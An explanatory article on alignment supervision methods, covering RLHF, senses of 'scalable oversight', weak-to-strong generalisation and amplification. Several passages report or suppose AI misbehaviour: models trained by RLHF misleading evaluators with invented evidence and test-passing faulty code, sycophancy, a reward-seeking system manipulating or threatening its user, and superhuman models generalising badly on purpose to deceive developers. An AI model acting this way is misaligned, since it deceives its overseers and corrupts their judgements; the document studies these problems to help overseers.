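# Fixed-strength versus capability-bootstrapping alignment techniques

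## Supervision and the meanings of "scalable"

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Most of the methods in use depend on supervision. A supervisor, or overseer, judges whether a model's behaviour was good, and a training procedure then adjusts the model towards the behaviour the supervisor approved. The supervisor can be a person working alone, an AI model, or a person with AI help.

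When people judge without AI help, supervision stays about as good as human judgment, however capable the models become. Supervision might improve as models do if AI systems help with the judging. Researchers have called both kinds of method "scalable", using the word in at least four different senses.

### How judgements train a model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to predict the next piece of text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The loop has four steps:

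1. Labelers write examples of good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the labelling, and this stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and labelers rank them. This stage used 33,000 prompts.
3. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts how well labelers would like the answer.
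4. The first model answers a further 31,000 prompts, for which no human labels exist. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the first model towards answers with higher scores.

Steps 2 to 4 can then repeat, with labelers comparing answers from the improved model. This small amount of human input had a large effect. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3 answers (21% versus 41%).

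The reward model learns to predict which answers labelers prefer. In the usual formulation, if it gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the observed rankings as probable as possible, whether or not the preferred answers are correct. If labelers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, an accurate reward model gives the wrong answer the higher score, and step 4 produces more answers like it. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and do not claim that it aligns the model to human values in general.

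The quality of the judgements therefore matters more than one would expect from their small number. A few tens of thousands of rankings shape the model's behaviour on every prompt it receives, and any consistent mistake in them carries over to its responses.

### Supervisory strength

Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, drew the resulting problem as a graph in a February 2023 talk. In Leike (2023), *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the horizontal axis is task difficulty and the vertical axis is AI progress. A sloping line shows that AI can do harder tasks as it progresses. A vertical line marks the difficulty of tasks that people can reliably evaluate, which does not change with AI progress. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross, because beyond it the model attempts tasks its labelers cannot judge.

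The graph is a simplification, since tasks that are hard to do can be very easy to judge. Leike's example in the talk was chess, where one only has to look at who won. There is also probably no single crossing point, because people reach their limits sooner on some subjects than on others. As of July 2024, Leike thought the crossing still lay ahead for ordinary chatbot answers. He said in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that people hired to review these answers could usually tell whether they were good.

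In the same talk he reduced the supervisor's job to answering a yes-or-no question without an answer key, such as whether a statement is true, whether one response is better than another, or whether a person came to harm somewhere in an AI agent's long series of actions. Supervisory strength here means the range of tasks on which a supervisor reliably gets such questions right. More labels alone do not widen that range, and more care widens it only so far. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper and colleagues (2023) classed simple mistakes from lack of time, attention or care as a tractable problem. They considered it a fundamental problem that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

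A fixed-strength method is one whose supervisory strength depends on unaided human ability. The main example is RLHF with human labelers. A developer can raise the strength somewhat by hiring specialists, but only up to the ability of the best available specialist, and that limit doesn't rise as the model under training improves. A capability-bootstrapping method uses AI to help with supervision, with the aim that a better model will yield a stronger supervisor. The main proposals are amplification (a person splits a question into parts and passes them to AI assistants), recursive reward modelling (assistants trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones) and debate (two AI systems argue before a weaker judge). The definition covers any method designed this way, even one that fails to make anyone a better judge.

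### Four meanings of one word

The oldest use of the phrase "scalable oversight" concerns the time and money that supervision takes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose designers want it to maximise something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible or whether the user seems pleased. It can do well on those signals by sweeping the mess under the rug, even though it would do badly on the full inspection.

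Their main suggestion was to show the robot its true reward only occasionally and have it learn from the rest of its experience as well. The robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and that a check for visible dirt is a quicker but rougher predictor. It would have to learn when each predictor is reliable. As a first experiment, they proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, to see whether learning stays nearly as fast as with full feedback. In this sense, a method is scalable if it can learn well from a small amount of good supervision, for example by getting the benefit of ten thousand careful inspections from a hundred. This assumes that the user, given a few hours to inspect the office, would judge it correctly.

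Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had used "scalable" differently in his 2015 essay *Scalable AI control*. He called an approach scalable if it would keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems became more capable. He ruled out techniques that would eventually break down or would need continuous innovation to keep pace. A training method would be durable in this sense if developers could apply it to each new generation of models with the same result and no new ideas.

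Christiano gave two examples of methods that are not scalable. In one, a user holds a button that controls a learning system's reward and presses it when the system does what they ask. That would work with weak systems. But if the system is a world-class party planner, the user can no longer tell a good plan from one that only looks good, and so rewards plans that look good. The system also has reason to manipulate, deceive or threaten the user, since all of these can get the button pressed. This second problem does not depend on how well the user judges plans, because someone with perfect judgement about parties can still give in to a threat.

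The other example is a car that learns to drive by copying a human expert. A person takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to the brake lights ahead, and a faithful copy reproduces the delay, however good the learning algorithm becomes. A system given the goal directly (do not crash, arrive quickly, keep the ride smooth) could brake sooner. The copy doesn't turn against anyone, but it counts as unscalable because Christiano defined the problem of AI control as the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can pursue other values. If safe systems fall behind, the gap grows, and so does the temptation to skip the safe version. He made the same demand in slides from January 2017, also titled *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), where the aligned version of a system has to be nearly as efficient as the ordinary one and has to stay so "as the ingredients improve".

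Christiano attached two qualifications to the definition that later uses of the word often omit. A method is scalable only relative to some kind of progress. AI can progress in different ways, so one has to say whether the method should keep working with faster computers, better optimisation, richer classes of model or something nobody has foreseen. For systems that learn from a reward, a convenient test is whether the method would still be safe in the extreme case where the system picks whatever output gets the highest reward. This test assumes that nobody gets any better at designing rewards, which Christiano himself found implausible. He used the assumption to find problems worth working on, and his own guess was that doing nothing special would turn out fine.

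The other qualification is that "scalable" has to allow some adaptation, since hardly any algorithm carries over to a very different setting without changes. Christiano would accept an extra 1% of difficulty in deploying each future system, or a constant amount of effort per new problem. He ruled out methods that rely on insights nobody has had yet, or on an amount of work that is unknown or large relative to AI research as a whole. Given both qualifications, a claim that a method scales is incomplete unless it specifies what the method scales to and how much additional work that requires.

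Leike used the word in a more limited sense. In the 2023 talk he hoped that AI help with evaluation would let developers "continue to scale a bit further" while their systems stay sufficiently aligned. His example was a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points at a line and names an input that makes it fail, a person can check the claim with much less effort. In this sense, a scalable method extends reliable supervision some distance past what people can judge unaided, and that distance may well be finite. Leike (2022) conceded in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that recursive reward modelling "won't scale indefinitely", but added that it does not need to. It has to reach far enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research done by AI.

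The phrase "scalable oversight" now mostly refers to reach, the ability to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, and the definition does not mention a supervision budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee more capable ones, and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. The older meaning, which concerns the budget, is still in use. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as reasons for the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks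 from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the 2016 and 2022 definitions together and reports finding no literature on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

In the newest sense, which can be called compute conversion, a safety method is scalable if it can turn extra compute into extra safety. Jesse Hoogland (2025), who directs the research organisation Timaeus, argued in *The Sweet Lesson* that AI safety should scale with compute. The title plays on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who held that general methods that can use ever more computation tend to beat methods built on human insight. If capabilities grow mostly because developers use more compute, a safety method that cannot convert compute into safety will fall behind. A debate protocol would be scalable in this sense if a longer and deeper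 exchange gave better grounds for trusting the verdict. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly calls for ways to put more compute productively into intent-following, honesty and monitoring.

### Where the meanings come apart

Affordability and reach are the meanings of "scalable" that are easiest to confuse, because AI judges appear to offer both. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains the difference most clearly. Developers increasingly delegate oversight to cheap AI systems, which score behaviour in training or monitor for problems after deployment. These judges can cover vastly more inputs than people can, but they are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

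Suppose human reviewers miss a certain kind of bug 40% of the time, and an AI judge trained on their verdicts misses it equally often at a thousandth of the price. If the misses were independent accidents, combining several verdicts on the same program would correct most of them. But if the judge misses the bug because neither it nor the reviewers understood that sort of program, it will repeat the mistake every time. A million verdicts would then leave the miss rate at 40%, and the developer could not tell from the verdicts alone. Supervision would be far cheaper but would not catch any more of these bugs.

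The extra volume can still be useful, because occasional careful checks may keep a system well behaved on average while allowing rare failures that do great harm. An excellent judge that reviews one case in ten thousand will usually not see these failures, but a mediocre judge that reviews every case has a chance of catching some of them.

The opposite combination is also possible. The DeepMind paper supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI-assisted oversight can settle whether any given action is acceptable, and concludes that for very powerful models, checking every action this way would still require too many resources. The slides of Leike (2019) list "economical" and "scalable" as separate things to want from a solution. Work with AI agents now runs into both problems at once. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision struggles when an agent acts faster than a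 person can review its work, and also when it operates outside the reviewer's expertise. A bigger review team might keep up with the agent's speed, but it would do little about the lack of expertise unless the new reviewers knew something the old ones did not, and past a certain difficulty nobody available to hire will know it.

A technique that turns more compute into better results won't necessarily keep working as systems become more capable, either. The car that copies a human driver improves with more compute until it copies the driver almost perfectly, including the driver's reaction delay, and then stops improving. Improvement with compute on today's systems is therefore weak evidence about future systems unless one also knows what limit it is approaching.

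There is something closer to a real disagreement between durability and reach. Christiano did not want to settle for techniques that eventually break down or that depend on other people's future discoveries. Leike was content with a technique that eventually breaks down if it first lets people supervise AI systems capable of finding its successor. By Christiano's standard, that plan relies on the kind of unknown insight he wanted to exclude. Leike would presumably reply that the insight no longer has to come from people. That helps only if people, with whatever AI assistance they then have, can tell a sound alignment proposal from one that only looks sound.

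## Where human-only supervision stops, and what generalisation can add

People can usually judge work better than they can produce it, and the size of that gap largely determines how capable a model fixed-strength methods can supervise. Without AI help, people can supervise a model by showing it what to do, judging what it did, or following its reasoning step by step, and each of these methods stops working at a different point.

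### What people can do, judge and follow

On most tasks, imitation is the first kind of human supervision to reach its limit. A model trained on demonstrations learns to produce what the demonstrators would produce. It can work faster than they do, combine the skills of different specialists, and perhaps do slightly better than any one of them by averaging out their mistakes. But if nobody available can prove a theorem, there is no demonstration of the proof to train on.

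RLHF is limited by how well labelers can judge answers rather than how well people can write them. Labelers only compare answers, so training can make the model's answers better than any in the human demonstrations. Once labelers can no longer tell which answer is better, their preferences depend on length, tone or whatever else they can still see.

When people check reasoning steps, they mark each step of the model's written argument as valid or faulty. Someone who doesn't know whether a theorem is true may still be able to confirm that line 12 follows from line 11. But each step has to be small enough to understand, and there have to be few enough steps to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians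 must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof takes up roughly 17 million lines of code. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, a person would need about 5,900 days to read it.

The order of the three limits varies by task. Anyone can see who won a game of chess, so a program trained on wins can become far better than any human player. A program rewarded only for moves that a grandmaster could follow and approve would probably stay close to human play. The order is reversed for a long legal argument, because a reader can judge a lot from the steps but almost nothing from the conclusion alone.

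### Why judging is usually easier than producing

Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, though filling it in may take an hour. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and most of them believe, without a proof, that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Leike argued that checking is easier than doing well outside computer science too. People can tell which athletes are good without being able to play as well themselves, and they can choose between smartphones without being able to build one.

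Leike conceded some exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption. (Someone in the audience noted that digital signatures work the other way, because they are very hard to forge but everyone can verify them.) He also doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good. In these exceptions the evaluator lacks information that would settle the matter, such as the key, a memory of having signed, or knowledge of how the policy will turn out. A labeler judging a much more knowledgeable model could easily be in the same position.

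Leike claimed that alignment research falls on the favourable side. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he wrote that he probably would not have come up with the weak-to-strong approach described below, but that once his colleague Collin Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing. This is one example, and it is easier to judge whether an idea is worth trying than whether a finished method is safe.

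In a footnote to the same post, Leike wrote that in the InstructGPT experiments the team observed a gap of approximately 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute between what its generalist workers could demonstrate and what they could evaluate. Pretraining compute is the computation spent on a model's initial training on text. Roughly, if a model wrote answers as good as the workers' own, the workers could still usefully judge answers from a model trained with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

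That is a large advantage for RLHF over imitation. But the figure comes from one pool of workers and one set of prompts, which people had sent to a service that OpenAI has since retired, and the footnote does not explain how the team measured it. There is no reason to expect the same figure for other tasks, such as reviewing cryptographic code. The advantage is also fixed, so models that keep improving will eventually exceed it.

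### Why more labels do not raise the ceiling

The obvious remedy for unreliable raters is to hire more of them and take a vote. That corrects independent slips but not shared ones, as with the AI judge that kept missing the same bugs. Suppose raters judge items as right or wrong. On 80% of the items each rater is correct 70% of the time. The other 20% contain something that misleads people, and there each rater is correct only 40% of the time. A single rater then scores 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. If the raters err independently of one another, majority votes do as follows:

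| Raters voting | Correct on ordinary items | Correct on misleading items | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 79% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

As more people vote, the overall score rises to about 80% and then levels off. On misleading items, the average rater is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes the wrong verdict almost certain.

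A reward model fitted to these raters learns the same error. If raters have a 40% chance of preferring the right answer, the usual formula for preferences scores it about 0.41 points below the wrong one. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't remove it.

Training against the reward then increases errors on the misleading items. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked this out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for an idealised form of RLHF, in which the trained model gives an answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers. If the model in the example starts out choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer, then at β = 1 it gets 60% of the misleading items wrong, just as a single rater would, and at β = 5 it gets 88%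 wrong. Over the same range, its accuracy on the ordinary items rises from 70% to 99%. The training is therefore a success by the average score, since overall accuracy is about 81% at β = 5, up from 50% before training.

Their general result covers any behaviour one might want to track. Let g be 1 when an answer shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not. The change in how often the behaviour occurs is

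E_trained[g] − E_base[g] = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E_base[e^(βr)],

where "base" is the model before this training and the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities rise together) is over the base model's answers. So a bad behaviour becomes more common if it is over-represented among the answers that the reward model scores highly. If the base model nearly always answers a question the same way, there is little to amplify. But a few bad answers with extremely high scores can dominate when β is large, even if bad answers score lower on average. Gentle optimisation can therefore look safe on a reward model that fails under strong optimisation.

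Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. In their experiments, reward models often rewarded agreement over correction, which caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. This penalty is useful, but someone has to know about a bias before they can penalise it, and the most worrying rater errors are probably the ones nobody has noticed.

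The example understates a problem with RLHF because it fixes the share of misleading items at 20%. If raters reliably overrate a certain kind of essay or program, training a model for their approval makes it produce more of that kind, and the misleading share grows.

### Evidence that approval can rise without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to answer a two-choice question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program to solve a problem. They asked 35 readers hired online and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

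Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on questions, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. The judges' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. With the reward model built for the question task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests the judges thought of.

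People widely cited the study as a natural example of the problem, but its evidence now looks much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that it cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened examples did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to sound convincing.

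They then reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and correctness disappeared. In a further run, they kept the newer model but truncated the stories again. Accuracy was barely above chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original effect was fragile even when text was missing.

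Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where truncation affected about a third of the problems. They say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team said it had left the story out deliberately, because real people with little time cannot check a long reference for every answer either.

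The study is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF on tasks that raters can judge, because withholding the text from them was a bug, and honest answers were rewarded once it was fixed. It is a fair model of tasks beyond the raters, where nobody can supply the missing information. The critics themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on user feedback has caused misleading behaviour in real products.

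*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some separate evidence about language that misleads without necessarily being false. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

### Checkers that do not depend on human judgement

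Alpöge's proof is far too long for people to check, but a computer can check it because it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small piece of code called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and that all the steps were valid.

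A checker of this sort fits neither family of methods, because it isn't limited by human ability as RLHF is, and it doesn't need a capable AI system to help with the judging as debate and amplification do. Shapira and colleagues observe that if a reward based on tests or proofs favours bad answers, someone has specified the check wrongly. A reward learned from preferences can favour bad answers because it accurately reflects what raters like.

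Human limits return when someone has to specify what the checker should check. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, along with a Lean version that passed the checker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that, a month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does describe a solution, but anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean version was relying on a text that no machine had checked.

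Software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases someone wrote down. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The full suite averaged 34 tests, so a program could earn the reward and fail all the others.

The larger restriction is that most tasks cannot be checked automatically. A checker can confirm that a program returns the right output, but not that medical advice suited the patient or that a research plan was worth funding. Nobody yet has a formal definition of honesty that a machine could test a model's answers against. Supervision on tasks like these still depends on human judgement.

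### Weak-to-strong generalisation

One response is to leave that judgement as weak as it is and hope that the model learns something better than its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They reasoned that a capable model already knows a great deal from pretraining. If it can write complicated code, it should have some sense of whether that code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which knowledge the developer wants the model to use, and imperfect labels might be enough for that.

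Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to test this on, so they put a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with mistakes. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels. This was the student.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels instead. Its score was the strong ceiling, the best the student could reasonably have done.

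They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. The student has recovered half of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor.

PGR measures how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling the student closes, so a higher PGR does not always mean a better student. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy to supervise two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 42%.

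The main experiments used language models whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers | About half for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor; about 25% with the smallest supervisor | An added "confidence loss" raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
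| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% across small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT (predict which answer people preferred) | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations added roughly 10–20 points |

The confidence loss reinforces the student's own predictions by training it on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's current right-or-wrong prediction, with up to 75% of the weight on the prediction. If the supervisor labels an answer wrong with near certainty and the student rates it as more likely right, the target at maximum weight is about 75% "right", so the student can keep disagreeing. This helps when the student's predictions are mostly correct. Otherwise it entrenches the student's mistakes, and the method lowered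 performance on some datasets.

The reward modelling results bear most directly on RLHF, and they were the worst. Passing labels through intermediate models, which helped in chess, did not help here, and Burns and colleagues could not explain why the task was so much harder than the language tasks. They measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences, and did not use it as a reward model to train another model. A student with a high PGR could still make a few consistent errors, which a model trained against it would learn to exploit.

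### Which mistakes the student copies

A student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them and have a PGR of zero. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore depends on the student predicting its training labels imperfectly, a point the research group EleutherAI makes in *Weak to strong*, its write-up of later experiments. Burns and colleagues had already seen signs of this in reward modelling. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data ended.

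How much the student improves on its labels depends on whether their mistakes have a pattern it can learn. In one experiment, the OpenAI team built two sets of labels with the same accuracy. One contained random errors, and the student trained on it did far better than its labels. The other came from a supervisor that the student could simulate exactly, and the student barely improved on it. The distinction between ordinary and misleading items also applies to a model that learns from the raters' labels.

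They also made the supervisor trivially easy to copy by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated its opinion. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The confidence loss, which had worked best, gave little protection, and PGR with it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

More encouragingly, larger students in the main experiments copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students, though they had more capacity to do so. If that held for human supervisors, generalisation would improve as models did. But language models have had no special practice at predicting a smaller model's mistakes, whereas they have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues list this among the reasons their results may be too optimistic. Learning to predict what a person would say could well be easier for a future model than learning what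 is true.

Another of their reasons is that the models' training text probably included much of the tested knowledge, in places like online forums. Nobody has written down superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to draw out. The vision experiment addresses this in part, because its students were pretrained without labels and still outperformed their supervisor. But people are good at image classification, so the experiment doesn't show that the same would work for knowledge people lack.

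### A leap of faith

Researchers use "weak-to-strong generalisation" for both this experimental set-up and the techniques they test in it. *Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique* argues that, going by its stated motivation, it is a model of the problem of supervising superhuman systems, though most people discuss it as a kind of solution. As a solution, it has a weakness that does not appear in the experiments, where Burns and colleagues could compute the PGR because they had the correct labels. On a task that people cannot judge, there are no correct labels, so nobody would know whether the PGR was 0.8 or zero.

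Leike, who co-wrote the paper, called relying on the method in that situation a "leap of faith on generalization" and said he was not a fan. Developers might have plenty of evidence from tasks they can check, and could occasionally run an extremely expensive check on one they usually can't. But he expected superhuman models to understand when their developers were taking that leap, which makes it a natural time for a model to act against them. A model that wanted to mislead them could generalise well on every task with known answers and badly on the rest.

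He still saw uses that don't require the leap. Developers could train a model with AI-assisted supervision and then use a separate reward model, trained by weak-to-strong methods on human labels, to look for disagreements. They could also use weak-to-strong methods to get more out of a small number of expensive AI-assisted judgements.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Ansh likewise described stronger oversight and better generalisation as two approaches to the same problem, and said researchers should freely mix and compare them. Stronger oversight improves the labels, while better generalisation improves what the model learns from them. In one of his hybrids, a rater comparing two answers can ask the model to criticise both before stating a preference and a confidence level. The developer then trains the reward model only on the confident comparisons. Ansh was unsure how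 anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques work on models that deliberately act against their overseers, though he did not think this was fatal.

Ansh also suggested a plan that relies less on generalisation. He proposed training a model on hard problems in a field where people can check the results well, such as secure cryptography, and hoping that it generalises to a different field of similar difficulty, such as alignment research. The usual plan is to train on easy problems and hope that the model generalises to hard ones. The chess experiments of Burns and colleagues give Ansh's proposal some support. Models trained only on easy puzzles, with correct labels, improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. Ansh is guessing that generalising between fields would work better,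 and he notes that a scheming model could probably tell the two fields apart.

Leike roughly estimated how much each factor might contribute. His target was models up to about four orders of magnitude of pretraining compute beyond human level, which he thought would be enough to automate alignment research. He allowed one order for plain weak-to-strong training and one or two for the fact that judging is easier than producing, which leaves one or two for AI-assisted supervision or other techniques. He called the total of four an educated guess with sizeable error bars, and the poor reward-modelling result is a reason to be careful about the estimate for weak-to-strong training.

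## Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Under Leike's estimate, AI-assisted supervision still had to cover one or two orders of magnitude of compute. Amplification and recursive reward modelling, two of the oldest designs for this kind of supervision, both begin with tasks that people can supervise alone. People train a model on those tasks, use it to help them supervise harder ones, train another model on the result, and repeat.

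### Iterated amplification

Christiano's 2016 post *Capability amplification* gives the example of a question-answering system that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person can ask it easier questions and learn that solubility is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person can then conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble, without already knowing any chemistry.

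This is amplification, and it is slow, since one answer now takes several questions and a person's time. Distillation makes it fast again. Developers collect many answers of this kind and train a new model to give them in one step. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes a full round as

A(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(n))),

where H is a person, A(n) is the model after n rounds, and Amplify(H, A(n)) is the person working with many copies of that model. The rounds go like this:

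1. A(0) is useless, so H answers only the questions a person can answer alone. Distillation gives A(1), a rough copy of an unaided person.
2. H takes harder questions, splits each one into parts, gives the parts to copies of A(1) and combines their answers. Distillation gives A(2).
3. H gives still harder questions to copies of A(2), each of which can now do alone what took H and several assistants in the round before.

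Suppose H uses ten assistants per question. A(1) then stands in for one person, A(2) for a person with ten helpers, and A(3) for 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 people. Each round makes the imaginary team about ten times larger. Nobody has to assemble this team, because each round needs only one person and ten calls to a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that training discards the decomposition, and that the final model may learn to treat the whole problem at once instead of working like a team.

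The assistants can answer a wider range of questions after each round, but H still decides which subquestions to ask, how to weigh the answers, and what a good answer is. When a city compares two designs for a transit system, assistants can estimate construction costs and waiting times, but someone has to decide how much longer one neighbourhood may wait so that the whole system costs less. There is no external measure of the right trade-off, so Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn it from the way H combines the answers. They also train a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so they consult H much less often, although the standard that model applies still comes from H.

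### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling requires the person and the assistants only to judge an answer, not to produce one as in amplification, so it can also benefit where judging is easier than producing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward function from the user, as RLHF does, because users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want. In the recursive version, as *AI Alignment* describes it, human feedback alone trains the first agent, and each trained agent then helps people give the feedback that trains the next.

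Leike explained the idea in his 2023 talk as a series of levels:

| Level | Who can evaluate the task reliably | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person alone | Reporting a bug, with the line and an input that triggers it |
| 2 | A person with a level 1 assistant | Writing a whole code base, judged with the bug-finder's help |
| 3 | A person with a level 2 assistant | Work whose evaluation is itself too hard to check without a level 1 assistant |

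With a perfect bug-finding assistant, people could supervise a model that writes code they could neither write nor debug. Leike noted that a real assistant might miss some problems. Rewarding it for bugs that people confirm teaches it not to raise false alarms. But people can't confirm a bug it doesn't report, so the reward teaches it to be thorough only if someone knows which bugs it should have found, for instance because they planted them.

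Some reported bugs are also hard to confirm. If proving that a bug exists takes a complicated test case, checking the test case is a level 2 task, and the person needs another assistant to look for bugs in the test. Leike wanted developers to arrange these dependencies without loops, because a person who used the code to validate the test and the test to validate the code would learn nothing about either.

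He hoped that machines would eventually do all the cognitive work of evaluation, so that people could concentrate on expressing their preferences. People would then have much the same job as H in amplification. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would learn a reward function from the amplified overseer and train the model to maximise it, which is more or less recursive reward modelling.

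### A 500-page book

Suppose a person can summarise five pages well, or merge ten short summaries into one, but has no time to read a 500-page novel. The person cuts the book into 100 pieces and calls an assistant to summarise each one. Ten more calls merge the summaries in groups of ten, and a last call merges the ten results. The 111 calls form the same pyramid as the 111 people above.

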